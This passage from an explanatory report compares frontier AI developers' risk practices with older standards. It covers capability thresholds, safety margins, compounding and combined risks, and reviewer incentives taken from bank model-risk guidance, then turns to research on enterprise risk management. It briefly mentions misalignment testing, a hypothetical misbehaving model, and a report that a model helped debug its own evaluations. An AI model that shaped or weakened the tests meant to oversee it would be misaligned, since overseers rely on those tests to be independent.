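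Anthropic also limits access according to danger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic runs its formal tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays a similar role to OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment as the areas covered. The conclusions rely on comparisons with other Anthropic models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

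Discrimination is not one of these areas. A developer may test a model for bias, publish the result and delay a launch because of it, but a bad result would not automatically trigger the procedures that a bad result on weapons would. Fairness has a similar position in bank guidance, where the most formal checks also concern something else.

### How these practices differ from established standards

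Ziosi and colleagues compare what frontier developers do with older safety standards. They distinguish problems that lack a scientific answer from those where developers' practice conflicts with the standards and those where companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. In US aviation, for example, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, but frontier developers set their own thresholds, which mostly concern what a model can do.

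A model's skill at hacking does more damage if many criminals can use it and few companies have patched their software, but a capability test would give the same score either way. Capability thresholds are even less suitable for discrimination, since a model can become much better at assessing résumés and still discriminate against one group. Ziosi and colleagues mention a proposal to set thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, but they report serious difficulty in expressing harms to rights in risk management terms.

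Companies also use thresholds differently. Under their 2025 policies, crossing a threshold could lead Meta to withhold a model or stop developing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic used thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needed. Under the second approach, a model can be very dangerous without its safeguards and still reach customers. The decision to release it then depends heavily on how well the safeguards work, as it did with Astra.

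The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin, which developers' own policies often lack. Suppose a company will add safeguards when a model succeeds at 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and testers measure 42%. If a user with better prompts could raise the success rate to 55%, the model has already passed the threshold. A company with a margin of 15 points would have acted at 35%.

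Another problem is the choice of baseline. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the difference between a new model's risk and that of something already available, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. This avoids blaming a model for information that anyone can find in a library. But if a company allows each model to be 10% riskier than the last, then after ten releases the risk is

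$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times as high as at the start, although every model passed. Even a genuine improvement can coincide with more harm. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it three times as many tasks, there will be 50% more misbehaviour in total.

Developers also tend to accept or reject risks one at a time. If a model has 20 independent risks and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance of at least one such harm is

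$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

A company could accept each 1% risk without noticing the combined 18% risk. Older standards include methods for combining risks, one of which allows a risk to increase if other risks fall by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods work for frontier AI. They also leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. This is probably the most important question for a company that manages all its risks together, because the answer determines whether a good result on cybersecurity can make up for a bad one on discrimination.

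### Why good tests may not change a product

The authors of the 2011 bank guidance thought hard about office politics. They wanted models to face "effective challenge", criticism from informed and objective people who can bring about changes. According to the Federal Reserve letter that introduced the guidance, this takes competence, incentives and influence. One way to see why all three matter is to follow a serious fault through the company:

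$$P(\text{fixed}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{fixed} \mid \text{reported})$$

Suppose reviewers find 90% of faults, report only half of those because objections annoy their manager, and persuade the developers to fix half of what they report. The company then fixes about 23% of its faults. Perfect tests would raise this only to 25%. Letting the reviewers hold back the product until every reported fault is fixed would raise it to 45%, if they kept reporting at the same rate. The research areas mainly supply better tests, so joining them may achieve little in a company where reviewers are afraid to speak or easy to ignore.

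Reviewers are especially likely to keep quiet if they report to the head of the product they are reviewing, who may also decide their pay. Separate reporting lines help, but the FDIC text advises judging independence by results. A useful sign is how often reviews have led a bank to change a model or how it uses one. A safety team that has approved 50 launches in a row without requiring a change is more likely to have little influence than to have seen only excellent products. The guidance recommends linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. If pay depended on the number of objections, reviewers could pad their reports with trivial ones.

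A company can't rely on a model's users to find its faults either. They tend to focus on what affects their own results, and are less likely to question an error that benefits them. A sales manager whose bonus depends on sales will soon notice if a model turns away good customers, but may not ask why it approves so many bad ones. Rejected applicants have the strongest reason to complain about a hiring model, but they don't work for the company.

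Separate budgets create a similar problem. A product team might be able to fix its hiring software for €300,000, which would save the legal department €400,000 in expected settlements. The company would gain €100,000, but the product manager would see only a cost. The bank guidance partly deals with this by giving every model an owner accountable for its performance. A shared budget would also help. Neither would be enough if the benefit went entirely to applicants, because no department would save any money.

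Launch deadlines reduce the time for testing. In Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger argues that Anthropic did not have enough time to test that model properly, though he thinks he would probably still have released it after proper tests. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's complaint that Anthropic, under time pressure, used the model itself to debug the software for its evaluations. These are the opinions of outsiders about one launch. But the basic worry about time is easy to justify. If a model fails badly in one task out of 1,000 and testers can run 1,000 tasks a week, the chance of seeing no failure is

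$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

after one week and about 5% after three.

Managers may also prefer what they can count. A developer can report after every training run what share of jailbreaks a model resists, whereas harm to someone's rights may never produce a clear number. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. A team whose bonus depends on raising a selection ratio may choose prompts that give a high one. The 2011 guidance's advice to use several tests and report a range of results is useful here too.

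This guidance draws on supervisors' experience and gives no figures on how common these problems are. Banks also differ from AI companies in that they have had supervisors who examine their models and can punish unsafe conduct. We expect weak incentives to cause at least as much trouble in a company without such a supervisor, but we are inferring this from how the incentives work.

### Does it pay to manage risks together?

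Many firms already use enterprise risk management (ERM), which brings financial, operational, strategic and other risks into one process instead of leaving each to a separate department. Economists have studied whether it makes firms more valuable. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011), in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, examined US insurers, so that differences between industries could not distort the comparison. Their measure was Tobin's Q, which compares what investors think a firm is worth with the value of its assets. For an insurer, it is roughly

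$$Q = \frac{\text{market value of shares} + \text{book value of liabilities}}{\text{book value of assets}}$$

They found that insurers with ERM were worth roughly 20% more.

The obvious objection is that successful firms may be more likely to adopt ERM in the first place. Hoyt and Liebenberg therefore estimated two relationships together, one for which insurers adopt ERM and one for what affects their value. In simplified form:

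$$\text{ERM}_i = 1 \ \text{if } \gamma' w_i + u_i > 0, \qquad Q_i = \beta' x_i + \delta\,\text{ERM}_i + e_i$$

Here $w_i$ contains characteristics that affect how likely insurer $i$ is to adopt ERM, such as its size, and $x_i$ contains other influences on value. Among these, the *Value of ERM Synopsis* mentions dividends, the share of stock insiders own, and how strongly the share price moves with the market. The effect of ERM on value is $\delta$. The terms $u_i$ and $e_i$ stand for everything the data leave out, such as managers' talent. The method allows $u_i$ and $e_i$ to be related, since talented managers might both adopt ERM and raise the firm's value in other ways, but it depends on statistical assumptions about these unobserved factors.

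The size of the effect is a reason for caution. An insurer with assets of €10 billion, liabilities of €8 billion and shares worth €2.5 billion has a Q of 1.05. If ERM raised this by 20%, to 1.26, the shares would be worth €4.6 billion, an increase of 84%. It is hard to believe that a new way of organising risk management would do this by itself, so some of the difference probably reflects other strengths of the firms that adopted it.

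It is also hard to tell which firms really practise ERM. Some researchers look for the appointment of a chief risk officer, but a firm can create the title without changing anything else. *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* instead used a five-point scale to score how developed firms' programmes were between 2006 and 2011. Firms with mature programmes were worth about 25% more, and senior executives' involvement was among the aspects that mattered most. That fits with the bank guidance on support from the top, but committed executives might also run the rest of the business well, which could explain some of the higher value. Among European insurers, the estimated advantage of a high-quality programme was much smaller, about 6.5%.

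Even a reliable estimate would measure the wrong thing for our purposes, because a higher share price reflects what investors expect to gain, not what other people lose. ERM is meant to help a firm choose its risks well, which may involve taking more of them. For example, the lender's wrongful rejections cost applicants €2 million a year but cost the lender only €5,000 in expected lawsuits. If a correction costs €300,000 a year, prevents all the wrongful rejections and brings in €100,000 of profit from the extra loans, it leaves the lender €195,000 a year worse off. The lender's value should fall slightly, although the applicants gain about ten times what the lender loses.

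A direct test would measure wrongful rejections, data leaks and similar harms at companies before and after they combined their risk teams, and at comparable companies that kept theirs separate. Outside researchers would have to measure the harms in the same way at every company rather than rely on the companies' own incident logs, because a joint team that looked more carefully would probably record more incidents at first, even if fewer people were being harmed.
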